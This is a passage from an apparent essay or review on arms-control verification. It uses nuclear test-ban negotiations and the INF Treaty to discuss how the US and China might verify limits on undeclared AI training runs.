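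Suppose there were 20 suspicious tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give them a 15 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would give them 35 per cent. A scientist can calculate these chances but can't say which is good enough, because that depends on how much harm one secret test would do and how the tester would react to the risk of discovery.

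Nancy Gallagher, the political scientist whose history of nuclear verification Daley draws on, argues that how much doubt a government tolerates is a political choice. Technical evidence narrows the options, but politicians can also exploit it. American experts knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and insisted that any remaining risk was too great. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity in secret. In an example SIPRI gives from later negotiations, President Nixon told his team to demand on-site inspections if the Soviet side proposed banning missiles with several warheads. His chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known the demand had little chance of success.

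Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have so much influence only because adequate inspections would usually endanger national security. If inspections were harmless, governments could accept enough of them to satisfy the other side's sceptics. But Coe and Vaynman's own account of the INF Treaty also fits Gallagher's argument, because it shows that the danger posed by inspections was itself a matter of political judgement. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they decided that their generals were hiding incompetence and waste rather than vital secrets. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives domestic politics a larger part, arguing that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

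In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Ronald Reagan, proposed that verification is effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to deny the violator its benefit. To apply this standard to AI, the American and Chinese governments would have to decide how large an undeclared training run must be to matter, how likely they must be to detect it, and how quickly. They would also have to revise their answers as developers learned to do more with less computation. Daley recommends that scientists from both countries test monitoring systems together before negotiations begin, so that opponents can't invent a new technical objection whenever a deal is close. An international group of experts set a precedent by preparing the verification system for a later nuclear test-ban treaty, but the work took two decades.

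In 1963 the two governments failed to agree on the number of inspections for a full test ban, and other disagreements also stood in the way. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. A full ban with three inspections a year might have missed some secret tests, but without one the two governments went on to carry out more than a thousand underground tests that the treaty allowed.
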